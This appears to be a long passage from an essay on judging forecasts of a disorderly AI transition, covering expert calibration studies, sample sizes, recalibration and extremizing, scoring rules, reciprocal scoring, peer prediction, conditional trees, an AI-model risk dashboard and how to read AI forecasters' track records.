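Whether the AI transition will be disorderly is a hard and disputed question, so experts' record on hard questions is a better guide to it than a record that includes easy ones. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock left out questions the experts would have found too easy, and that including them would have raised the hit rates. That is a fair objection to using the study to judge expertise in general. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) also complain, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, that reviewers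 exaggerated how badly the experts did.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, benefited from short deadlines and precise wording. More than 2,000 volunteers competed in a tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011 to 2015. The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that they were asked whether an EU member would withdraw by a target date and whether Japan's Nikkei share index would close above 9,500. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions had deadlines between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

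Friedman reports that events the volunteers rated at 95% happened about 85% of the time, so they were wrong about three times as often as they expected. They did much better than the officials, but their questions had clear yes-or-no answers within a year.

### Where near-certainty works

Weather forecasters are far better calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied about 25,000 rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued in Chicago over four years in the 1970s, and found that the stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Cato Unbound notes that accuracy fades after a few days, and that beyond a week "you might as well flip a coin".

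Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often give poor probabilities when they lack background data or feedback on outcomes. A forecaster of the AI transition has little background data and won't get feedback for years.

Intelligence analysts can be too cautious. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts covered periods of up to about a year. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they had estimated. One reason they were more cautious than Friedman's officials may be that policymakers would hold them to what they wrote in their reports. The unit also chose what to forecast, and some of its forecasts look fairly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start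 an offensive war within six months.

Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Giving those cases partial credit made the average score only slightly worse. But a forecast of "disorder" without a precise definition would probably have been left out too.

| Group | Questions | Stated confidence | How often they were right |
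|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 1977 experiment | Facts, clearly worded | 100 to 1, or 99% | 73% |
| Officials, in Friedman | Mostly current facts, some dated forecasts | 95% | 62% |
| Tetlock's political experts | Politics and economics, 1 to 5 years ahead | "Sure thing" | About 73% |
| Good Judgment volunteers | Precise questions, mostly 1 to 12 months ahead | 95% | About 85% |
| Canadian analysts, in Mandel and Barnes | Up to about a year ahead, unclear cases removed | 90% | More than 90% |
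| Weather forecasters | Rain within a day or so | High | Close to what they stated |

None of these groups was forecasting anything like a social transformation over a decade or more. The short, clear questions at the bottom of the table gave the best results, so someone forecasting disorder shouldn't assume she would do as well.

### Building a calibration table

Anyone can check a forecaster's record with a spreadsheet. The checker first collects all the forecaster's resolved forecasts, including the ones that went badly, and takes one probability per question at a point chosen in advance, such as a week after the question opened. Otherwise the forecaster could improve her record by moving to 99% the day before the answer comes out. The checker then groups the forecasts into bins by probability and compares each bin's average stated probability with the share of its events that happened.

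Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts, all at 50% or above:

| Bin | Forecasts | Average stated probability | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 60 | 60% | 35 | 58% |
| 70–84% | 50 | 77% | 38 | 76% |
| 85–94% | 50 | 90% | 43 | 86% |
| 95–100% | 40 | 97% | 36 | 90% |

Her overall record looks fine, because she expected 79% of the events to happen and 76% did. The top bin looks worse, with four misses in 40 forecasts when she expected about one. If her true hit rate were 97% and the events were independent, she would have four or more misses only about 3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

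The top bin also mixes claims of very different strength. Suppose she rated 20 of those events at 95% and the other 20 at 99%. Four misses would be a poor result if they were all in the 95% group, and a much worse one if they were all in the 99% group, where she expected one miss in every hundred.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, publishes a calibration chart for its community's forecasts, and a reader can examine the top bin in the same way. The number of questions in the bin and the date of each forecast both matter. Suppose a platform has 300 questions in its top bin and 290 of the events happened, or 97%. If 200 of those forecasts were made in the final week, when the news had nearly settled the answer, and all 200 were right, then the remaining 100 have a hit rate of only 90%. A good chart for the community also doesn't show that any single member is well calibrated, because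 combining many people's forecasts cancels some of their individual errors.

### How many forecasts it takes

A perfect record in the top bin may not mean much either. If a forecaster's true miss rate is 5%, her chance of getting *n* independent forecasts right in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 59. So it takes 59 correct forecasts in a row to rule out, at 95% confidence, a miss rate above 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes 299, and above 0.1% takes 2,995. A single miss raises the first two requirements to 93 and 473 forecasts.

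A forecaster who makes five near-certain forecasts a year would need about 12 years to reach 59 and about 60 years to reach 299.

| True hit rate | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of 59 out of 59 | Chance of 299 out of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 36% | 4.9% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 4.95% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

Getting twenty out of twenty forecasts right is decent evidence that someone is better than the Good Judgment volunteers, whose hit rate of 85% would produce such a run only 4% of the time. But it barely distinguishes a forecaster who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 99% of the time. The second is only 2.3 times as likely to produce the run, even though their odds of being right on each forecast are more than five times as high.

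The test can also fail good forecasters. Someone whose true hit rate is 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 forecasts, and would then fail if no misses are allowed.

### Why twenty AI forecasts may count as two

Those sample sizes apply only if the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI often aren't. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2024 that, by the end of 2026, AI would pass a certain mathematics benchmark, METR's time horizon would exceed eight hours, AI would write most of a laboratory's code, and 17 similar things would happen. All 20 predictions depend heavily on models continuing to improve at about the same rate.

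Suppose there is a 90% chance that the trend continues, in which case all 20 predictions come true. If it breaks, each has a 50% chance. Each prediction then has a probability of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%, so a forecaster who says 95% every time is exactly right. But her chance of a perfect record is 90%, compared with 36% if the predictions were independent. The other 10% of the time, she gets about half of them wrong. Her record therefore mostly shows whether the trend continued.

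Statisticians can convert such a record into an equivalent number of independent forecasts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *ρ* is the correlation between any two outcomes. In the example *ρ* is about 0.47, so 20 forecasts carry as much information about her hit rate as two independent ones. Making more forecasts would add little information, since the effective number would be only 2.1 even with 299.

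The big studies have a milder version of this problem. Friedman's 63,130 judgments cover a little over 250 questions, so on average about 250 officials answered each one. A trick question that fooled most of them would add hundreds of errors at once. But 250 questions on a wide range of military, economic and political subjects are still a far better test than 20 on AI progress.

A forecaster's record may also be on the wrong subject. Being right about benchmarks shows that she understands how AI improves, but to forecast disorder she must also be right about courts, legislatures and banks. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasting skill can be quite specific to a subject. In forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.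 The samples were small and the researchers list many flaws in the design, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Correcting a forecaster who is usually too sure

If a long record shows a steady bias, a reader can correct for it, which is called recalibration. The simplest method is to replace the stated probability with the share of past forecasts at that probability that came true, so a Good Judgment volunteer's 95% becomes 85%.

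Mandel and Barnes used a formula instead. If *f* is the stated probability, the corrected probability is

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

This amounts to raising the odds to the power *a*. When *a* is above 1, forecasts move towards 0 or 100%, and when it is below 1, they move towards 50%. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, so the best value for their forecasts was above 1, at 2.2. With that value, a forecast of 75%, or 3 to 1, becomes about 11 to 1, or 92%. The adjustment reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it fit these same forecasts best, so it would probably help less with new ones.

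They also tried rounding the corrected values to the unit's own scale, which turned 90% into 100%. That worked well on average, but it would be reckless for a forecast of disorder, because a forecaster who says 100% leaves no room for being wrong.

The corrected estimate depends heavily on which record is used. A stated 95% becomes 62% if the forecaster resembles Friedman's officials and 85% if she resembles the Good Judgment volunteers. The Canadian formula would raise it to 99.8%, but that is an extrapolation, because the unit's scale had no step between 90% and 100%. A reader without a record of her own has to decide which group she most resembles. The volunteers seem a generous choice for someone with years of forecasting and regular feedback, and 85% is probably too high for most other people.

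A correction that works for short forecasts may fail for long ones. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If that holds for AI, a forecaster's record of overestimating change a year ahead could be a reason to lower her estimate of disorder by 2027, but a poor reason to lower her estimate for 2045.

Forecasters can also correct themselves slightly. Friedman had a random group of 689 officials spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier scores, which measure squared error (lower is better), averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen the information. Both groups would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

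### When a group should be more confident than its members

Pooling forecasts sometimes justifies a correction in the opposite direction. Forecasting researchers average a group's probabilities and then push the result towards 0 or 100%, a method they call extremizing. Tetlock explained the idea in a master class for Edge (2015), using a thought experiment in which President Obama's advisers all give the same estimate, 75%.

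If the advisers have shared everything they know, their estimates rest on the same evidence, and the president's estimate should also be 75%. But suppose one has seen satellite images, another has a human source, and neither knows what the other knows. If each adviser started from even odds and has independent evidence, each one's evidence multiplies the odds by three. The combined odds are then 9 to 1 (90%) with two advisers and 243 to 1 (99.6%) with five, although none of them would go above 75% alone.

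The starting point matters as much as the independence. If the advisers all began at 90% and came down to 75%, each has found evidence against the claim. Each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third of what they were, so two together take 9 to 1 down to 1 to 1, or 50%. Pushing the advisers' average towards 100% would therefore move it in the wrong direction. Tetlock and colleagues recommend methods that start from the base rate and measure how far each forecaster has moved from it. They expect a simple average to be enough when forecasters have the same information and differ only through random error.

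Jonathan Baron and colleagues give another reason to extremize in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Nobody can give a probability above 100%, so random errors near the top of the scale mostly pull an average down. If two people say 99% and a third says 60%, the mean is 86%. The median, 99%, avoids this problem without extremizing, but it also ignores whatever the third person knows.

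There is good evidence that extremizing can work. In the second Edge (2015) class, Tetlock listed it among the four main reasons for the Good Judgment Project's success, along with choosing good forecasters, training them and letting them interact. The project had large groups answering short-term questions, and it could tune the method on hundreds of outcomes. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock advises extremizing in proportion to how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints are.

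By that standard, estimates from most groups of AI forecasters should be extremized little or not at all. If 50 researchers have all read METR's reports and each puts the chance of disorder at 90%, the pooled estimate should stay near 90%. It could go higher if they had reached 90% separately, one by studying court backlogs and another by studying how banks failed in earlier crises. Even then, somebody would have to check that the individual forecasters weren't already overconfident, because extremizing would make the overconfidence worse.

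### Why one forecast can't be calibrated

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability. Even if 95% is a sensible degree of belief in a disorderly transition, nobody can show that this one forecast is calibrated, because the observed frequency of a single event can only be 0% or 100%.

The outcome would still give a little evidence about whose forecast was closer. If one person puts the chance of a disorderly transition at 99% and another puts it at 95%, a disorderly transition would barely favor the first person, who gave it only 1.04 times the probability that the second did. An orderly transition would favor the second person much more strongly, because they gave it five times the probability that the first did. Neither result would show how often either person is right when they feel that sure.

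To learn that, a reader has to look at the forecaster's other near-certain forecasts and decide whether they are similar enough to be relevant. The most useful ones would be about institutions and resolve within a year or two, such as whether a regulator will publish a technical standard on time, whether a court will clear a backlog by a given date, or whether a state will pay unemployment claims within three weeks. A forecaster who expects institutions to be too late could start making such forecasts now, about different countries and policy areas so that they don't all depend on the same parliament or budget.

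## Scoring a forecast whose outcome is vague, distant or disputed

A calibration table shows whether events a forecaster rated 95% likely happened about 95% of the time, but not which of two forecasters did better. Researchers compare forecasters using scoring rules, and the choice of rule matters most when forecasts are close to certainty.

### The price of a miss

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The Brier score is

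(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is

−ln(probability given to what happened)

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives disorder a 95% probability gets a Brier score of 0.0025 if it happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. Her logarithmic scores are 0.05 and 3.00.

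Under both rules, a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected Brier penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Her choice of *p* doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Her expected logarithmic penalty, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest at *p* = *q*. Some sensible-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and *o*, someone who believed 90% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 90% and only 0.10 for saying 100%.

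The two rules treat exaggeration very differently. Here are the expected penalties when the true chance is 90%:

| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.0998 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.100 | Infinite |

Saying 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty by 9% and the logarithmic penalty by 44%.

The Brier score barely separates very confident forecasters. If two people forecast the same 100 events, one at 99.9% and the other at 95%, and three of the events don't happen, their Brier totals are almost the same, at 2.99 and 2.95. But the first person expected one miss in a thousand forecasts, and the actual rate was thirty times that. The first person does much worse on the logarithmic score, with a total of 20.8 against 14.0.

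The logarithmic score is the better choice for comparing these two forecasters, but their ranking can then depend on a single question with a disputed answer. With one miss instead of three, the 99.9% forecaster would be ahead, with 7.0 against 8.1 (lower is better). With two misses, she would be behind, with 13.9 against 11.0.

Prizes can also undo the incentive to be honest. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people on leaderboards by their accuracy relative to others in the same challenge, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. In a one-question contest where everyone believes an event is 90% likely and only the best score wins, someone who says 99% while the others say 90% would win nine times out of ten.

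### If competent judges would disagree

Suppose an event is certain to happen, but 8% of competent panels would deny afterwards that it had. The best forecast of a "yes" ruling is then 92%. Saying 99% would raise the expected logarithmic penalty from 0.28 to 0.38, even though the forecaster is right about the event. No argument about the speed of AI could justify 95% on that question unless the wording were first improved so that no more than 5% of panels would deny the event.

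An organiser can instead correct the score, but only if they know how often the panel errs. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes surrogate scoring rules, which build a stand-in for the outcome from other people's predictions and then adjust for its errors. The same adjustment works for a panel. Suppose the panel rules "no" in 8% of cases where the event happened, and never wrongly rules "yes". If the ordinary penalty is *A* when the event happened and *B* when it didn't, the corrected penalty is (*A* − 0.08*B*)/0.92 after a "yes" ruling and *B* after a "no" ruling. The corrected penalty averages *A* when the event happened and *B* when it didn't, so the forecaster can report her belief about the event and ignore the panel.

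Panels of judges vary widely in size. One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which makes him the only judge. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A single judge rules out a split vote, but forecasters are then partly predicting Bostrom's opinions, and he might decline to answer.

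*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about engineered pathogens that is settled by a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists. The answer is "yes" if at least 60% of the panel agree that creating a pathogen that could threaten human extinction will probably be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% agree that creating it would probably cost less than $5 million.

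More judges help if their mistakes are independent. If each has an 80% chance of ruling correctly, a majority of five is right 94% of the time and a majority of 15 is right 99.6% of the time. But if the government spends a year insisting that the disorder was only a recession, all 15 may change their reading of "disorderly" in the same way.

A graded outcome keeps more information than a "yes" or "no". If 70% of the panel votes "yes", the organiser can set *o* to 0.7, and a forecast of 95% then has a Brier penalty of 0.0625. With this scoring, the best forecast is the expected share of "yes" votes.

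The panel can also choose between levels of disorder. For example, two forecasters might both give a 95% chance that at least two of the six signs suggested earlier for the United States will occur, while one gives an 80% chance of at least four and the other gives 20%. If exactly three signs occur, both forecasters get the same score on the question about two signs. Adding the Brier penalties for both thresholds, which is a simple version of the ranked probability score, gives 0.64 for the first forecaster and 0.04 for the second.

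The easiest precaution is to ask the panel to rule on invented cases before anyone makes a forecast. The organiser might write 25 short histories that she considers clearly disorderly and mix them with orderly and borderline ones. If the panel rejects two of the 25, 8% is a reasonable first guess at how often it would reject a real disorderly case, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 26%. She can also use the rejected cases to find wording that needs fixing.

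McCaslin and colleagues had their question writers look for hypothetical cases in which a question would resolve incorrectly. One expert wanted a question about AI locking many people out of some important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The writers turned this into five tests, and meeting any one of them resolves the question as "yes". One test is met if AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from accessing a significant part of their money for a year or more.

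According to the question's background, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. That is more than 1% of the population if each account had a different owner. If AI ran the fraud checks and the freezes lasted a year, the question could resolve "yes" through routine banking, without any crisis. None of the five tests covers the inadequate response, the part closest to a disorderly transition and probably the hardest to write as a test.

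### Reciprocal scoring

Even a perfect panel can't score a forecast until its outcome is known, which may take decades. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found few lessons in old long-range forecasts, because many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

Reciprocal scoring can produce a grade within weeks. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose these steps:

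1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Ask everyone the same question, such as the probability of a disorderly transition by 2045.
3. Find each team's median answer.
4. Pay each forecaster more the closer she is to the *other* team's median.

If a forecaster expects the other team to look hard for the truth, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the teams' Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they can't confer.

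Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers all match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing only her own answer. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, 500 million is the only stable answer.

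Their formal model also shows how the method can go wrong. The forecaster cares about being right, with weight *α*, and about matching the others, with weight *π*. Her best report is

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the answer she expects from the others) / (*α* + *π*)

A forecaster who expects the other forecasters to agree with her reports her own estimate. But if she puts the probability of disorder at 95%, expects the others to average 70%, and gives matching their average three times the weight of being right, she will report 76%.

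Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should recruit people known to be well calibrated, so that forecasters don't gain by betting on the other team's bias. They suggest large teams to stop people holding back private information. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure source, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will.

They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. They told one randomly chosen group that its forecasts would be scored against the actual outcomes using a Brier score, and another, the reciprocal group, that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group expected no scoring. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52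 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values that participants thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but weaker evidence for the method as designed. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters, not one another's. The participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth and aimed for that instead. The test also provides little evidence about forecasts decades ahead, where superforecasters have no comparable record.

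In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks in 2020 estimating how 13 US policies and policy bundles would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' rankings had a correlation of 0.83, but their forecasts were much less accurate than this agreement might suggest. Assuming no new policy, their combined median forecast was 280,000 US deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

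For AI, the choice of reference group could determine the forecast. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who disagreed about AI risk work together for eight weeks. By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. A forecaster paid for matching the reference group should say about 20% if that group is the concerned one and about 0.12% if it is the sceptics.

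More discussion probably wouldn't solve this. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the institute's larger tournament barely changed either side's views.

### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is one of more than 25 methods in Lehmann's review that grade answers without knowing the truth. The simplest rewards people for giving the same answer, which discourages them from using information only they have. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but labels it "lynx" because she expects other players to do so. A forecaster with an unusual reason to expect an orderly transition would have the same incentive to withhold it.

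Peer-prediction methods use the correlation between people's experiences to avoid rewarding simple agreement. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. Suppose that after one diner has a good meal, the next has a 70% chance of a good one, and after a bad meal the chance is 30%. The organiser converts each review into a forecast of the next review and scores that forecast. If the next diner is honest, a diner who enjoyed her meal expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.61 for saying so and 0.95 for lying. But if everybody else writes "good" regardless of their meal, a diner does best by writing "good" too, even after a bad meal.

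In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted score higher. If 60% of respondents call a transition disorderly and the average prediction was 45%, those who said "disorderly" gain ln(0.60/0.45), or 0.29 points, and those who said "orderly" lose about 0.32. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted.

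Lehmann doesn't yet recommend using these methods in science, policy or business. The evidence for them is sparse and weak, mainly because respondents can't work out how their answers affect their pay. But one study Lehmann reviews is encouraging for forecasts near 0 or 100%. Atanasov and colleagues found that scoring forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as a Brier score did.

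### Early indicators and conditional trees

A forecaster can also predict nearer events that would change her forecast of the distant one, and an ordinary scoring rule can grade those predictions. Suppose she gives disorder an 80% chance, and there is an even chance that some indicator occurs by 2030. If it occurs, she will raise her forecast to 90%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 70%. One measure of her uncertainty is the logarithmic penalty she expects for her own forecast. That penalty is 0.500 now and will average 0.468 once she knows whether the indicator occurred, so learning this removes about 6.5% of her uncertainty on average.

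McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used a measure like this to look for better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change the estimate and said by how much. These events form a "conditional tree", with a branch for each possible outcome. The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

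Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question to narrow the list, and were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each one that remained. In the final comparison, they rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

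The ninefold gain is relative to a very small baseline. On average, the new questions for 2030 removed only about 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best one, about AI locking people out, removed 3.6%, and much of that came from one person who rated it very highly.

The comparison also favoured the new questions, because the same eight people filtered and judged them, and nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction. All eight had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and a small sample of more worried experts had quite different preferences. Superforecasters ranked the pathogen question fourth out of 13, while the experts ranked it twelfth.

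Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, can't put extinction below 5% overall. Participants often broke this rule at first. Even coherent answers show only how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows whether they would be right to do so.

A forecaster of disorder would need to build her own tree of questions. A question about failing institutions removed only about 0.3% of either group's uncertainty about extinction, but it might be among the best for forecasting a disorderly transition. The question that superforecasters found most informative is closer to her subject. It is about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and it removed 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction.

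Even good indicators may leave most of a disagreement unresolved. In the project with concerned and sceptical participants, the Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the best questions for 2030 to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. The institute also found that, in its 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk. Indicators should be more useful for disorder in the 2030s than for extinction by 2100, because they are closer to the outcome in time and subject.

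### AI-made risk forecasts

The AI models' 0.01% estimate mentioned earlier, for a catastrophe within 12 months, came from a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the system runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

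The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the headline figure is their median. On September 10, their median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The 2050 figure is three times that of LEAP's human experts. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

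AIRO asks the models what would happen if AI improved faster than they forecast over the next six months. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%. This fits the idea that speed makes the transition more dangerous, but it doesn't test that idea, because both figures are the models' own forecasts. AIRO doesn't forecast disorder directly, though its forecasts of cumulative harm from AI incidents, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, come closer.

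The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. But ForecastBench can only grade questions that have already resolved, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts about 2050. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

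Causal questions are even harder to score, and a forecast that blames disorder on slow institutions depends on one. Alexander describes a test that the institute is developing with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. They can't rerun 2026 with an earlier AI law, but the game could at least show whether models can tell causes from correlations.

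Weekly forecasts allow one check that doesn't depend on the outcome. A forecaster who uses all her information shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If AIRO's figure for 2050 rose steadily for a year, that would suggest it started too low. A sudden jump would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a new model joining the group.

The methods measure quite different things if nobody ever observes the final outcome:

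| Method | What it still measures |
|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic score | Nothing, since *o* is missing |
| Panel ruling | The panel's opinion of whatever evidence exists |
| Reciprocal scoring | Skill at predicting another group's median |
| Peer prediction | Whether answers fit the pattern expected from honest people |
| Early indicators | Skill at predicting nearer events |
| Conditional trees | How far people expect nearer events to change their minds |
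| AIRO | The estimates of four AI models, given what they have read |

### When nobody would be left to pay

Lehmann describes a manager who asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, she gets nothing whatever her forecast was, so she does best to forecast zero, which earns the most if the firm survives. A forecaster of human extinction has the same incentive, because nobody would be left to score a correct warning.

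Disorder usually leaves plenty of people alive, but it could still interfere with payment. Suppose a forecaster believes disorder is 95% likely. She thinks the organiser will certainly pay after an orderly transition, but has only a 60% chance of surviving a disorderly one as a working organisation. Her best report is

(0.95 × 0.60) / (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1) = 92%

At a true belief of 50%, the same problem would lower her report to 37.5%. The distortion arises because the two chances of payment differ. If the organiser were equally likely to pay in both cases, even if that chance were only 10%, honesty would still be best. Lehmann makes this point about scientific studies. A funder can ask for forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate and pay for accuracy on just one, as long as the forecasters don't know which it will be.

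Reciprocal scoring avoids the problem by paying forecasters before the event. A bet can do the same if the optimist hands over money now and the pessimist repays it later if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to cause human extinction. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

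Ignoring interest, those terms favour Yudkowsky if he puts the risk above 50%. But they also amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone with credit card debt might accept them without being worried about AI. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will have the money in 2030.

An ordinary bet on disorder can pay out afterwards, but the odds people accept still won't exactly match their beliefs. Someone who thinks disorder is 80% likely, and would value a dollar twice as much in a disorderly world, should bet as though the probability were 89%. If she thinks her bank might freeze her winnings, the adjustment for that is downward. Alexander adds that prediction markets can pay only on observable events. A market could settle a bet on whether unemployment reaches 10%, but not on whether faster legislation would have prevented it.

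Long deadlines also make it hard to infer forecasts near 100% from market prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if the transition is disorderly. Someone who is certain that it will be, but could earn 4% a year elsewhere, would pay at most about 68 cents for the contract today. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, a price of 68 cents could therefore reflect either certainty or serious doubt.

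## Reading the track records of AI forecasters

Two scorecards from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". Of the five it had settled by September, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that nearly everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve.

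Both can be right, because they picked different forecasts. Bold predictions attract attention partly because most experts disagree with them, so a list of widely publicized predictions will contain many that were too bold. Todd mostly used numerical forecasts from survey panels, which tend to be more cautious.

A reader can avoid being misled by either kind of list by taking these steps:

1. Collect every dated forecast the person has published, not just the ones that they or their critics like to quote.
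2. Write down what would count as a hit before looking up the answer, and keep a count of the forecasts that are too vague to score.
3. Sort the forecasts into AI capabilities, adoption, economic effects, and laws and policy.
4. Compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes or that the recent trend continues.
5. Check whether the record includes anything like the event the person is forecasting now.

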